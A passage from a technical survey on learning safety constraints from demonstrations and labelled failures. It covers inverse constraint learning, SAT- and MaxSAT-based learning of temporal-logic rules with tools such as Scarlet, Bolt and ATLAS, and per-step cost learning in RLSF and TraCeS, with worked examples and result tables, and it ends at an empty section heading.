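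Mixtures of safe policies are then safe too. Suppose one driver's average cost is 4 and another's is 8. The learner knows neither number, but both drivers are safe, so the limit must be at least 8. Any policy whose average features lie between theirs has a cost between 4 and 8. In symbols, if φ is the vector of weights, f₁ and f₂ are the two drivers' average features and ξ is the limit, then for any mixing proportion p between 0 and 1

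φ·(p f₁ + (1 − p) f₂) = p(φ·f₁) + (1 − p)(φ·f₂) ≤ ξ.

The learner can therefore allow every mixture of the demonstrated policies and choose the one that scores best on a new task. It can't safely allow any other policy, because Lindner and colleagues prove that for each one, some combination of rewards and constraints would make it unsafe and all the demonstrators optimal. The demonstrators' goals matter only in a separate proof, which shows that with enough optimal or nearly optimal demonstrations, the mixtures come to include the best safe policy.

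The guarantee applies to a policy's average cost, not to the cost of each run. If half of a policy's runs cost 2 and the other half cost 12, the average is 7, so the policy satisfies a limit of 10 even though half of its runs exceed it. A safety rule, as defined in the first section, applies to each run separately. The two requirements are equivalent if costs are never negative and the limit is zero, because the average can then be zero only if every run costs zero.

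Kim and colleagues object that this learner can only replay what the experts did and may perform very badly on a new task. Results in small grid worlds partly support them. The method did no better there than an idealised imitator that picked the best demonstrated policy, except when the grid's dynamics changed and the imitator became unsafe. The objection was too strong in a driving simulator, where the method learned from cars turning left and right at a junction and then drove straight on safely. It scored much better than the imitator, although it needed around 200 demonstrations to score well. When the software found no policy within the mixtures, it fell back on a controller that stopped the car before the junction.

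### Newer methods and their results

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use the inferred constraint to build a safety filter. The filter relies on a barrier function, which assigns each state a number. The states with non-negative numbers form a region the system can always stay inside. When a controller proposes an action that could take the system out of this region, the filter substitutes the closest action that keeps it in.

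Here the known goal is a reference controller designed for the task without regard to safety. The method assumes that the expert follows this controller except where safety requires otherwise. A neural network learns to tell the expert's states from those that the filtered controller reaches, then labels new simulated runs as safe or unsafe. A second network learns the barrier function from these labels. In theory, an ideal version would also mark the states from which a crash is unavoidable.

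Yang and Sibai also trained a barrier function on true safety labels, so their experiment directly tests how well implied negative evidence can replace those labels.

| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, inferred labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot avoiding an obstacle | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
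| Car avoiding an obstacle | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai call the two comparable, which is fair for the pendulum, but the quadrotor collided eleven times as often with inferred labels. Part of the gap came from a shortcut that saved training time, and without it the collision rate fell to 9.3%. Knowing the goal still helped, since the quadrotor crashed in 66% and 75% of runs with two earlier methods that learn barrier functions from demonstrations without using the reference controller in this way.

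Other recent work learns a safe policy directly, without first learning the constraint. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) maximises reward while keeping the policy close to the demonstrator's. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents their next algorithm, SafeQIL, which allows more freedom. It estimates how likely each state is to have come from the demonstrations, then gives the agent mostly the task reward in familiar states and mostly a penalty in unfamiliar ones. Training also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state above a matching demonstrated one.

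SafeQIL was tested on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations per task. The table gives the average safety cost per episode, with the task reward in brackets. VICRL is a version of the inverse constrained reinforcement learning loop that keeps a probability distribution over constraints.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Agent with no constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 34 (5.3) | 63 (21.9) | 49 (27.5) | 0 (11.4) |
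| Circle inside a boundary | 29 (27.1) | 5 (26.3) | 392 (58.8) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons with a car | 70 (−3.8) | 35 (−14.1) | 299 (19.5) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push an object with a car | 57 (−0.6) | 56 (−9.1) | 245 (1.5) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, but its cost stayed well above the human's, which was zero. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL on the circle task and earned almost the same reward, but on the two car tasks it reached low costs while failing to do the task. The human scored higher than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks without any violations, so SafeQIL's remaining costs were not necessary for completing the tasks.

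The pushing task also shows a difficulty that is absent from the two-bridge example. The argument from goals requires a better-scoring run that the demonstrator passed up. The agent with no constraint had not found one, since it earned 1.5 on the pushing task and the human earned 7.5. Where its behaviour differed from the human's, it was more likely that the agent was bad at pushing than that the human was following a safety rule.

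### Where the inference goes wrong

All the methods that learn from a skipped reward depend on getting the reward right. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most algorithms assume the reward is known. If the assumed reward is wrong, the learner infers the wrong rule. Suppose it believes the maintenance script earns a point for every delete. It never sees a second delete, so it concludes the rule is "at most one delete", when there may have been nothing left to remove. Scobee and Sastry's walks through the empty room are a good safeguard, but they require a setting where the constraint is known to be absent.

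The demonstrator must also be good at the task. In the eleven-run example, forbidding the most attractive run multiplies the likelihood of the five demonstrations by 246 at β = 1, but by only 1.9 at β = 0.1, which describes a careless demonstrator. A learner that assumes too much skill will therefore treat bad habits as strong evidence of a prohibition. Yang and Sibai note the same effect in their filter, where the learned constraint grows to cover safe states that the expert neglected if the expert strays from the reference controller for reasons other than safety.

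Imperfect demonstrations do not always ruin the result. Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions in two tests, one with a speed limit and one with a forbidden area. The learner had recovered the true limits from clean demonstrations, helped by being told which variables mattered. It failed to recover them from the noisy ones, but its policy was still as safe as the noisy expert's and earned more reward. Demonstrations that violate the constraint do more harm. A single one prevents Scobee and Sastry's method from learning that constraint, just as one "r d" among the acceptable runs makes the search for the tightest rule fail.

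Errors about the demonstrator's reward or skill mostly make the learned rule too strict. The rule becomes too loose when a constraint never affects what the demonstrator does. In the KKT conditions, such a constraint has λ = 0 and drops out of the equations, like the speed limit for the driver who wanted to travel at 15. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and the true rules forbade diagonal moves up and to the left. Their method found other constraints from 100 demonstrations but missed this one, because an agent heading right would almost never make that move.

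More demonstrations of the same task barely help. Suppose the maintenance script must never send customer files outside the company, and sending them would waste time, lowering its reward by 10. With ten other runs of equal reward and β = 1, more than half a million demonstrations would be needed to raise the likelihood of this rule by the factor of 12.9 that five demonstrations gave earlier. Safe runs give practically no evidence about a hazard that no rewarding path approaches, however dangerous it is.

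Kim and colleagues reply that a learner doesn't need to know about places it will never have a reason to visit. This defence is reasonable as long as the tasks stay the same. If someone later asks the script to share a report with a customer, sending files outside becomes the quickest way to earn the reward, and the learned rule permits it.

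## The case for labelled failures: find the smallest rule that separates good runs from bad

Once the sample contains a failed run, the rule "allow everything" no longer fits the data. The learner can then look for the smallest rule that accepts every acceptable run and rejects every failed one, without having to prefer tight rules or reason about the demonstrator's goals.

Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, give the example of a robot that empties office bins into a rubbish container. In an acceptable run it visits the office and then the container, and in a failed run it visits the container first. The formula F(o ∧ F X c), where F means "now or at some later position", separates the two by requiring a visit to the office (o) and a later visit to the container (c). It doesn't mention the wet area of the floor,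 which the robot entered in neither run. The formula wrongly accepts two more failed runs, in which the robot keeps to the right order but crosses the wet area (w), so the learner adds G ¬w, "never enter the wet area". The acceptable run alone could not show whether avoiding the wet area mattered.

### Searching with a SAT solver

Neider and Gavran's algorithm fixes a size n and uses a SAT solver to look for a consistent formula of that size. It represents the formula as a graph with n numbered nodes, one for each distinct subformula. Each node carries an event or an operator, operators point to lower-numbered nodes, and node n stands for the whole formula. The solver has to choose true or false for three groups of variables:

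- x(i, λ): node i carries the label λ.
- l(i, j) and r(i, j): node j is the left or right child of node i.
- y(i, t, u): the subformula at node i holds at position t of run u.

Neider and Gavran then proceed as follows:

1. Start with n = 1.
2. Write clauses that make the graph a proper formula. Every node has exactly one label, every node after the first has one left and one right child (ignored if the operator doesn't need them), and node 1 is an event.
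3. Write clauses that make the truth values follow from the labels. If node i is "not" and its child is j, then y(i, t, u) must be the opposite of y(j, t, u). If node i is "j until k", then y(i, t, u) is true exactly when k holds at t or some later position and j holds at every position from t until then.
4. Require y(n, t, u) at the first position t to be true for every run u in P and false for every run in N.
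5. Run the solver. If it finds a solution, read the formula off the x, l and r variables. If it proves that there is none, increase n by one and return to step 2.

The first formula found is the smallest, because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size. The published version handles infinite runs that end in a repeating loop, but it is easy to adapt to finite ones.

The maintenance script example is small enough to check by hand. The acceptable runs are "b d", "r b d" and "r r", the failed run is "r d", and the operators are ¬, ∧, ∨, → ("if … then"), X, F, G and U. No formula of size 1, 2 or 3 separates the acceptable runs from the failed one. At size 4, the solver has 44 variables for labels, 12 for children and 36 for truth values. One solution is ¬(r U d). The table shows the formula's truth values at each position, with 1 for true.

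| Node | "b d" | "r b d" | "r r" | "r d" (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: r | 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 | 1 0 |
| 2: d | 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 1 |
| 3: r U d | 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 1 1 |
| 4: ¬(r U d) | 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 | 0 0 |

Step 4 uses only the first digit of each entry in the last row, which is 1 for the acceptable runs and 0 for the failed one. The formula forbids a delete that has only reads before it. This is exactly the backup rule, because the script has only three kinds of event. The search for the tightest three-state automaton used the same three acceptable runs and returned three rules, all wrong.

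The solver might not return this formula, because X d → b is also a solution of size 4. It means that if the second event is a delete, the first must be a backup, so it permits "d" and "r r d", both of which are violations. Neider and Gavran's tool can list several formulas of equal size for a person to compare. A second failed run, "r r d", would rule out X d → b. Adding weak until to the operators would also help, because r W b, which expresses the same backup rule, then separates the runs at size 3, and no formula of that size with a different meaning does. Which rule counts as smallest therefore depends on the operators that the engineer provides.

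### Why the formula has to be small

Without a preference for small formulas, a learner could list the first difference between each acceptable run and each failed run, as in the first section. This list always separates the sample, because the two runs in a pair must differ somewhere, but 100 runs of each kind require 10,000 descriptions. Each description refers to a fixed position, such as "the fifth event is a read", so it may not catch the same mistake one step later. The list's one use is to guarantee that the search over n eventually stops.

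A small formula, like an automaton with few states, has to generalise, but it may not generalise in the right way. Neider and Gavran defend small formulas mainly because people can read them. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023) appeal to Occam's razor for the same reason in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*. Readability is an advantage for a safety rule because an engineer can inspect a short rule before relying on it, but a true rule with many exceptions may not be short.

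### The cost of finding the smallest formula

Neider and Gavran tested their algorithm on 192 samples of 50 to 5,000 random runs, labelled with common LTL patterns. It often timed out on samples of more than about 2,000 runs, partly because the Boolean formula that encodes the problem can grow with the cube of the run length.

A better encoding can't remove the difficulty entirely, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Gold proved in 1978 that finding a small DFA from labelled examples is NP-hard. Fijalkow and Lagarde began studying the same question for temporal logic in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021), and Bordais and colleagues proved NP-hardness for full LTL.

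The proof translates 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a learning task. The goal in 3-SAT is to find true/false values for m variables that satisfy a list of conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The translation has two events for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and several events can hold at once. Each condition becomes an acceptable run in which its three events hold at every step, and each variable becomes an acceptable run in which both of its events do. In the only failed run, no event ever holds.

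A formula that joins one event for each of the m variables with "or" has size 2m − 1. It accepts all the acceptable runs exactly when the chosen events represent values that satisfy every condition. The difficult part of the proof is showing that if no such values exist, no other formula of this size can separate the runs, with or without temporal operators. The task is therefore hard even when there is only one failed run and nothing changes over time.

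Accepting a slightly larger formula doesn't always make the problem easy. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) studied formulas without "until". If the only operators are "next" and "and", a fast algorithm can find a formula at most three times the smallest size. But unless P = NP, no family of fast algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size.

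These results apply to the worst case of finding a small formula, not to finding any formula at all. In practice, an exact search on a small sample will often find an answer. With a large sample, an engineer has to restrict the kinds of formula or give up the guarantee that the result is the smallest.

### Building large formulas from small ones

Neider and Gavran's second algorithm lacks this guarantee. It runs the SAT search on small subsets of the sample, for instance three acceptable and three failed runs at a time, and collects the resulting formulas. It is more likely to select runs that no formula has yet classified correctly, and it stops when, for each pair of an acceptable and a failed run, at least one formula separates the two. A standard algorithm then arranges the formulas in a decision tree. Each branching point tests one formula on the run, and each leaf accepts or rejects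 the run.

With subsets of three, this method finished on all 192 samples, taking 21 seconds on average. On average, its formulas were 1.41 times as large as the smallest, although about 70% were the same size and a few were four times as large. One of the collected formulas was often the pattern that had generated the labels, so a few runs were enough to find it. This is encouraging, but random runs are an easy test because most are not close to the boundary between acceptable and failed.

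Raha and colleagues' tool, Scarlet, replaces the SAT solver with direct enumeration. The number of formulas grows roughly sevenfold with each extra symbol, so Scarlet enumerates only formulas that list events in a fixed order, along with their mirror images, such as G ¬w. It then combines them with "and" and "or". For the bin-emptying robot, F(o ∧ F X c) rejects the run with the wrong order and G ¬w rejects the two wet ones, so joining them with "and" rejects all three. Scarlet can return a formula early and keep improving it while it runs. It omits "until", so it can't express the backup rule for runs of every length.

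Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, take this division further with a tool called Bolt:

1. Enumerate all formulas, including those with "until", up to size 8. For each, store a bit for every position of every run. Operators then become quick operations on bits, so "next" is a shift by one place. If two formulas have the same bits everywhere, keep only one.
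2. If none of them separates the sample, stop adding temporal operators. Only the first bit for each run now matters, so many more formulas become duplicates.
3. Discard most formulas for which another one is no larger and classifies at least the same runs correctly.
4. Combine the remaining formulas with "and" and "or", keeping the 100 best of each size.
5. If this fails, split the acceptable or failed runs into two halves, solve each half and join the two answers with "or" or "and" respectively.

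Step 4 is the Boolean set cover problem. It has a solution exactly when, for each pair of one acceptable run and one failed run, some available formula accepts the first and rejects the second. Step 5 always finds a solution if one exists. But if the splitting continues down to single pairs, the result is the same kind of formula as listing differences pair by pair, though built from better component formulas.

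Bathie and colleagues compared Bolt with Scarlet on 15,595 tasks. They also compared Bolt with a tool that Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger published in 2024, which uses graphics processors (GPUs). This second comparison used the 11,038 tasks with runs short enough for the GPU tool. The table gives the number of tasks each tool solved within 60 seconds.

| Tasks | Scarlet | Bolt | GPU tool, shorter runs | Bolt, shorter runs |
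|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,468 of 15,595 | 14,374 of 15,595 | 10,948 of 11,038 | 10,259 of 11,038 |
| One acceptable run and many near misses | 3 of 500 | 304 of 500 | 308 of 320 | 284 of 320 |
| Several events must all occur, in any order | 1,304 of 1,800 | 1,082 of 1,800 | 1,174 of 1,200 | 710 of 1,200 |

Bolt was more than 100 times as fast as Scarlet on over 70% of the tasks, and its formula was no larger than Scarlet's in 98% of cases. The GPU tool solved more tasks than Bolt, but its formulas were further from the smallest known size on average. The improvement is large on the near-miss tasks, which are the most relevant to safety.

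However, the benchmark measures speed and formula size, not whether the formulas classify new runs correctly. Bolt's results show that finding a small separating formula is now practical for many samples, but not that the formula is the rule that produced the labels.

### Wrong labels

An exact learner must respect every label, including the wrong ones. If a reviewer marks one harmless run as a failure, the learner has to build an exception for it, and the formula grows. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, therefore let the formula misclassify some runs. They define its loss as

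loss = (acceptable runs it rejects + failed runs it accepts) / (all runs),

and look for the smallest formula whose loss is at most a chosen threshold κ.

The search uses a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy every hard clause and maximizes the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. The clauses that encode the formula's structure and meaning remain hard. The requirement to classify each run correctly becomes a soft clause, with weight 1/100 if there are 100 runs. The algorithm increases n until the satisfied soft clauses have a total weight of at least 1 − κ.

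*Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022), an overview of this work, describes a test on 148 samples from 12 formulas, with 5% of the labels changed and κ set to 0.10. On these altered samples, the MaxSAT learner was orders of magnitude faster than exact SAT learning, and it usually returned a formula when the exact learner reached its 15-minute limit.

The loss is a poor fit for safety if failures are rare, because it treats a missed violation as no worse than a false alarm. With 5 failures among 100 runs and κ = 0.05, the rule "allow everything" misclassifies only the 5 failures and meets the threshold, so the negative examples no longer add anything. Even if failures are common overall, a single example of an unusual failure looks just like a labelling mistake. Gaglione and colleagues' algorithm partly remedies this by letting each run have its own weight. If the five failures together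 carry half the total weight, "allow everything" has a loss of 0.5 and no longer passes. The engineer can also use hard clauses for carefully checked failures.

### Errors inside the runs

A run can be labelled correctly but recorded wrongly, for example because a sensor missed an event. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) therefore replaces each recorded run with a group of runs that might have produced the record. The group contains every run of the same length within a chosen Hamming distance k of the record. The Hamming distance between two runs is the number of places where an event is present in one and absent in the other.

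The learner selects members from each group, and the formula must classify every selected member correctly. A group counts as misclassified if the learner selects none of its members. The solver keeps the share of misclassified groups within a threshold and, as before, looks for a small formula. A two-step run with two possible events has a group of five members at k = 1. A ten-step run with three possible events has a group of 31 at k = 1 and 31,931 at k = 4.

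Fahim and colleagues generated runs from known formulas, altered some of the records and compared their method with two versions of the MaxSAT learner. One version also received the user's list of events that the formula had to mention, as their own method did. In the main example, an air-conditioning system (AC) must switch on one step after a room is both hot and occupied:

G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC).

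In three of four tests, their method returned G(AC → occupied), which means that the air conditioning runs only when someone is in the room. The true rule is the converse, that the air conditioning runs whenever someone is in the room. A broken unit that never switches on would satisfy the learned formula but violate the true one. In the fourth test, the method returned a longer formula that was no closer to the true rule.

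On six common patterns, the method again recovered none exactly. For "x₀ never happens", it learned only that x₀ does not happen at the first step. Its formulas were often closer to the truth than the plain MaxSAT learner's, but on three of the six patterns they were identical to those of the version with the user's list, so part of the improvement came from the list rather than the groups. Fahim and colleagues call the results preliminary, and the method cannot yet reliably learn safety rules from faulty records.

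Near misses are also a problem for this approach. Replacing a read with a backup changes two event values, so at k = 2 the group for the failed run "r d" contains the acceptable run "b d". The formula has to reject only one of the many runs in that group. Allowing for recording errors therefore makes near misses less informative, although they are the most informative failures when the records are accurate.

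### Constraints from the user

Labelled failures rule out some formulas, but the smallest remaining one can still fail to express the intended rule. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. In an acceptable run, the robot starts in A and then stays in B. In a failed run, it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. A learner may return A ∧ X G B, "start in A, then stay in B for ever", which separates the runs but does not include R.

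Their tool, ATLAS, lets the user write conditions on the formula's structure in first-order logic, such as requiring it to mention R or follow a certain pattern. The user can also set goals, such as using certain events as often as possible or staying close to an existing formula. ATLAS translates everything into a MaxSAT problem, with the conditions as hard clauses and the goals as soft ones.

In one example, two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. Given a recorded run, an ordinary learner can return a formula that means only that process 0 begins at its first line. ATLAS was also instructed to find a formula that describes something true at every step and mentions the shared section of the code as much as possible. It returned G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), which means that the processes are never in that section together.

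Zhang and colleagues tested ATLAS on 138 problems with such constraints, allowing three minutes for each. ATLAS found an expected formula for 113 of them, an unconstrained SAT learner for 35 and a learner with simpler templates for 13. The gap is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the problems to show the value of constraints and the other tools could not express all of the constraints. The more important issue is that the user must already know much of the answer, namely the critical events and the shape of the rule. ATLAS is also aimed mainly at experts in formal logic.

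### Restricting the search to safety rules

None of these methods searches specifically for safety rules. Suppose the sample contains only the acceptable runs "b d" and "r b d" and the failed run "r d". The smallest separator is F b, "a backup happens at some point". It permits "d b", in which the script deletes before backing up, and rejects a run that only reads. A monitor can't enforce F b, because a backup might still come later. If the search covers only safety formulas, F b is excluded, and the backup rule r W b is among the smallest that remain.

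The simplest restriction is to invariants, which have the form G φ with no temporal operator inside φ. Both conditions are necessary. Zhang and colleagues point out that a learner restricted only to formulas starting with G may return one such as G F a ("a keeps happening"), which is a liveness property. They applied the invariant restriction to a model of a voting machine, based on a real fraud in Kentucky. In the failed run, a voter leaves before confirming the vote, and a corrupt official enters the booth, goes back, picks another candidate and confirms. ATLAS found two invariants. One allows a candidate to be selected only while the voter is in the booth, and the other allows an official to be in the booth only at the password step.

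Like Anwar and colleagues' constraint network, invariants apply to each step separately, so they can't express the backup rule from the recorded events alone. A looser restriction allows any formula in the safety fragment that Cimatti and colleagues studied. In the SAT encoding, the engineer removes F, U, strong next and → from the possible labels and keeps G, weak until and weak next. Further clauses allow "not" only directly in front of an event, because ¬G ¬b is equivalent to F b. Every formula that remains is a safety rule. For automata, it is enough to add clauses that prevent any transition from a rejecting state to an accepting one.

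Labels can also apply to states instead of whole runs. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (2022), Rens, Yang and colleagues start from states that an expert has marked as safe or unsafe and look for a formula in a probabilistic temporal logic that holds in all the safe states and none of the unsafe ones. This suits systems in which the same action can have different outcomes, so the danger of a state depends on how likely a bad outcome is.

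Restricting the search to safety rules leaves some samples with no consistent rule. A safety rule that allows a run must also allow its beginnings, so a consistent one exists only if no failed run is the beginning of an acceptable run. Suppose a reviewer marks "r r" as a failure because the script never made a backup, and marks "r r b" as acceptable. No safety formula of any size can fit both labels, so a learner that keeps increasing n would never stop searching. The engineer can find this conflict by comparing the runs before the search starts, and then correct a wrong label or, if both are right, record when each run ended and set a deadline for the backup.

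## Labelled failures in control tasks: from one verdict per run to a cost per step

A monitor only has to accept or reject a run, so a formula is enough. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a cost for each step, because its training algorithm adjusts the chance of each action. Human reviewers usually watch a recording and say whether the run was acceptable, but not when or why it went wrong. Credit assignment is the task of dividing such a delayed verdict among the steps.

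*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane, which may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole but not at high speed on a clear road. Writing a cost and a limit that cover every such case is hard, but a reviewer can still judge the drive.

A safe verdict gives more information about individual steps than an unsafe one. If a run is safe, every initial segment of it is safe too, so each step was acceptable where it occurred. An unsafe verdict means only that at least one step, or some combination of steps, was bad, so a failed run of 1,000 steps may contain 999 harmless ones.

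### Copying the verdict to every step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that each step is safe or unsafe on its own. The reviewer divides a run into segments and marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. If pₜ is the estimated probability that step t is safe, the probability that a segment of n steps is safe is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. This product is hard to fit directly to the labels because it approaches zero in long segments, which makes training unstable. With 500 steps and a probability of 0.98 for each, it is about 0.00004.

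Their method, RLSF, therefore changes the formula for unsafe segments. It replaces 1 − p₁p₂…pₙ, the probability that at least one step was unsafe, with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the probability that all of them were. This is the wrong description of most failed runs, but it splits into one term per step. The learner can then copy each segment's label to all its steps and train an ordinary classifier. Unsafe steps always receive the right label, while harmless steps receive a mixture. The best estimate for a step that occurs g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones is

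p = g / (g + b).

The step gets a cost of 1 if p is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

This rule can misjudge steps that appear in both successful and failed runs. Suppose every drive begins by pulling out of the same driveway. If 40 of 100 drives fail, p is 0.6 and the learner assigns pulling out zero cost, but if 60 fail, p is 0.4 and it treats pulling out as unsafe. The step's cost therefore depends on the share of failures in the data, which tends to be high early in training.

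Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost can be wrong only by penalising safe steps. Every unsafe step gets a cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. They assume that the labels are correct and that the feedback covers every possible step.

In seven simulated tasks, RLSF received one label for each whole episode, from a script that knew the true cost. Two of these tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, used walking robots with a speed limit. After training, fewer than 0.3% of the robots' steps were unsafe, and they earned 83% and 94% as much reward as the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost. The overestimated costs reduced reward more on Car Circle, where RLSF earned 9.4 and the other algorithm earned 14.3. Raising the cost limit by a constant recovered some of the lost reward, but someone has to tune the constant, and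 too large a value removes the guarantee.

Other tasks needed a label for every step. In the highway driving tests, an untrained car drove so dangerously that a reviewer would have marked every longer segment unsafe, leaving no safe segments for comparison.

### Rules that depend on what came before

The assumption that each step is safe or unsafe on its own fails for the maintenance script. Its acceptable runs were "b d", "r b d" and "r r", and its failed run was "r d". A read occurs three times in the acceptable runs and once in the failed run, so its p is 3/4. A delete occurs twice in the acceptable runs and once in the failed run, so its p is 2/3. Neither step gets a cost, so the learner allows "r d", even though the reviewer marked it as a failure. A better fit would not help because RLSF, like Anwar and colleagues' constraint network, ignores earlier events and so can't express the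 backup rule.

TraCeS handles such rules with a recurrent neural network that processes the run one step at a time and updates a short numerical summary of everything so far. It computes the cost of a step from the summaries before and after it, so a delete can have zero cost after a backup and a high cost without one. The robot's policy also receives the summary, because it must distinguish these two situations to act differently in them.

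### Survival as a product of steps

TraCeS also uses the fact that a violation is permanent. The probability that a run has not yet violated the rule therefore never rises during the run, so the network can express it as a product of survival factors between 0 and 1, one for each step. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, which turns the product into a sum.

The table works through a drive of three steps. The second column gives the share of the remaining survival probability that each step removes.

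| Step | Share removed | Survival factor | Survival so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drift to the edge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Cross the line at speed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.916 |

The network gives this drive a 36% chance of being acceptable, and the costs of its steps add up to −log 0.36, or 1.02. The training loss is also 1.02 if the reviewer labelled the drive "safe", and −log(1 − 0.36) = 0.45 if the label is "unsafe".

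Both losses depend only on the total cost, so an unsafe label raises the costs of all three steps equally. Training can learn different costs for the steps only from other runs. If cars also drift to the edge in many acceptable drives, the labels on those drives lower the cost of drifting again, and training has to attribute the failures to crossing the line.

RLSF relies on the same kind of comparison, but TraCeS doesn't treat every step of a failed run as bad. In the driveway example, pulling out can still have zero cost even if 60 of the 100 drives fail, provided another step explains the failures. TraCeS avoids the collapsing product by adding logarithms and capping each step's cost at 7.

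The user then chooses what share of runs should be acceptable, normally 90%. TraCeS enforces this by keeping the average total cost at or below −log 0.9, which is 0.105. By Jensen's inequality, this limit guarantees an average survival probability of at least 0.9, but it can be stricter than necessary. For example, suppose 95% of a policy's runs have a survival probability of 1 and the rest have 0.01. The average survival probability is about 0.95, which meets the 0.9 requirement, but the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit, so TraCeS would make the policy more cautious.

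The full procedure alternates between learning the costs and learning the policy:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Ask for labels on the runs whose total cost is most uncertain.
3. Retrain the network on all the labelled runs so far.
4. Use the network's costs to improve the policy with a standard algorithm for reward under a cost limit, then return to step 1.

### Results on 12 control tasks

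Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks. Four involve circling inside a boundary, four moving fast under a speed limit, and four running along an avenue between two boundaries. Each bad step has a cost of 1, and a run is acceptable if its total cost is at most 25. A script labelled the runs by this rule, but TraCeS had no access to the costs or the limit.

The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was at most 25. C-T is a simple network that learns a cost for each step and a single limit, with no memory of earlier steps. PPO-Lagrangian is the standard algorithm that TraCeS uses in step 4, but here it is given the true costs.

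| Method | What it knows in advance | Tasks within the limit | Labelled runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Costs and limit | 7 of 12 | None |
| RLSF | Limit | 7 of 8 | 3,244 to 15,227 |
| C-T | Neither | 5 of 12 | 6,000 or 12,000 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 12 of 12 | 2,627 to 8,832 |

C-T is the fairest comparison for TraCeS because it starts with the same knowledge. When both methods had only 1,000 labelled runs per task, TraCeS still met the limit on all 12 tasks, while C-T met it on two. RLSF is a closer competitor. It earned more reward than TraCeS at a much lower cost on two of the speed-limit tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, although it used more labelled runs.

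The counts exclude the labelled runs that Low and colleagues used to train the network before the robot began learning. When they repeated four tasks without this pretraining, TraCeS met the limit on all four but earned less reward.

The averages may also hide violations. TraCeS aims for 90% of runs to be acceptable, but its results give the average cost instead of the percentage of acceptable runs. On one task the average was 24.7, so many individual runs could have gone over 25.

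The learned costs were highest near the step at which a run's total crossed the limit. In these tasks, that step is no worse than the earlier bad ones. The learned cost therefore shows when a run became unacceptable, but an engineer trying to find everything that contributed to the failure would also need to check earlier steps.

TraCeS was less robust to wrong labels than the paper's summary suggests. Low and colleagues call it robust to moderate noise, and it stayed within the limit on three of four tasks when a random 10% of labels were wrong. On Hopper, however, just 5% of wrong labels raised the average cost from 18.0 to 33.9. With 20% wrong, TraCeS exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks.

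### When the reviewer gives only one verdict

For the main TraCeS results, the script labelled each run every 20 steps, or every 5 on the avenue tasks, rather than once per run. A 1,000-step run labelled every 20 steps therefore had 50 labels. Each label recorded whether a violation had occurred so far. Since a violation counted for the rest of the run, the labels gave the learner the interval in which the run first went over the limit.

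Low and colleagues tested the harder case, in which each run gets a single label at the end, on four tasks. The table compares the average costs with those from repeated labels. The limit is again 25.

| Task | Repeated labels, 1,000 runs | One label each, 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 50.8 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 6.2 |

The learner with one label per run met the limit on only two tasks, despite having five times as many runs. However, it had fewer labels in total, 5,000 against tens of thousands. A person can probably provide most of the missing information by noting roughly when a run went wrong, which is less work than giving 50 verdicts.

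One small test did use one verdict per run, from a human reviewer who judged whether a simulated robot fell within 150 steps. Each method learned from 100 of these labels. TraCeS kept the robot upright in 67% of test runs, RLSF in 50% and C-T in 33%. Each figure is an average of only three repetitions, and the results for TraCeS varied widely, so its lead over RLSF is uncertain.

### Learning a reward from failed demonstrations

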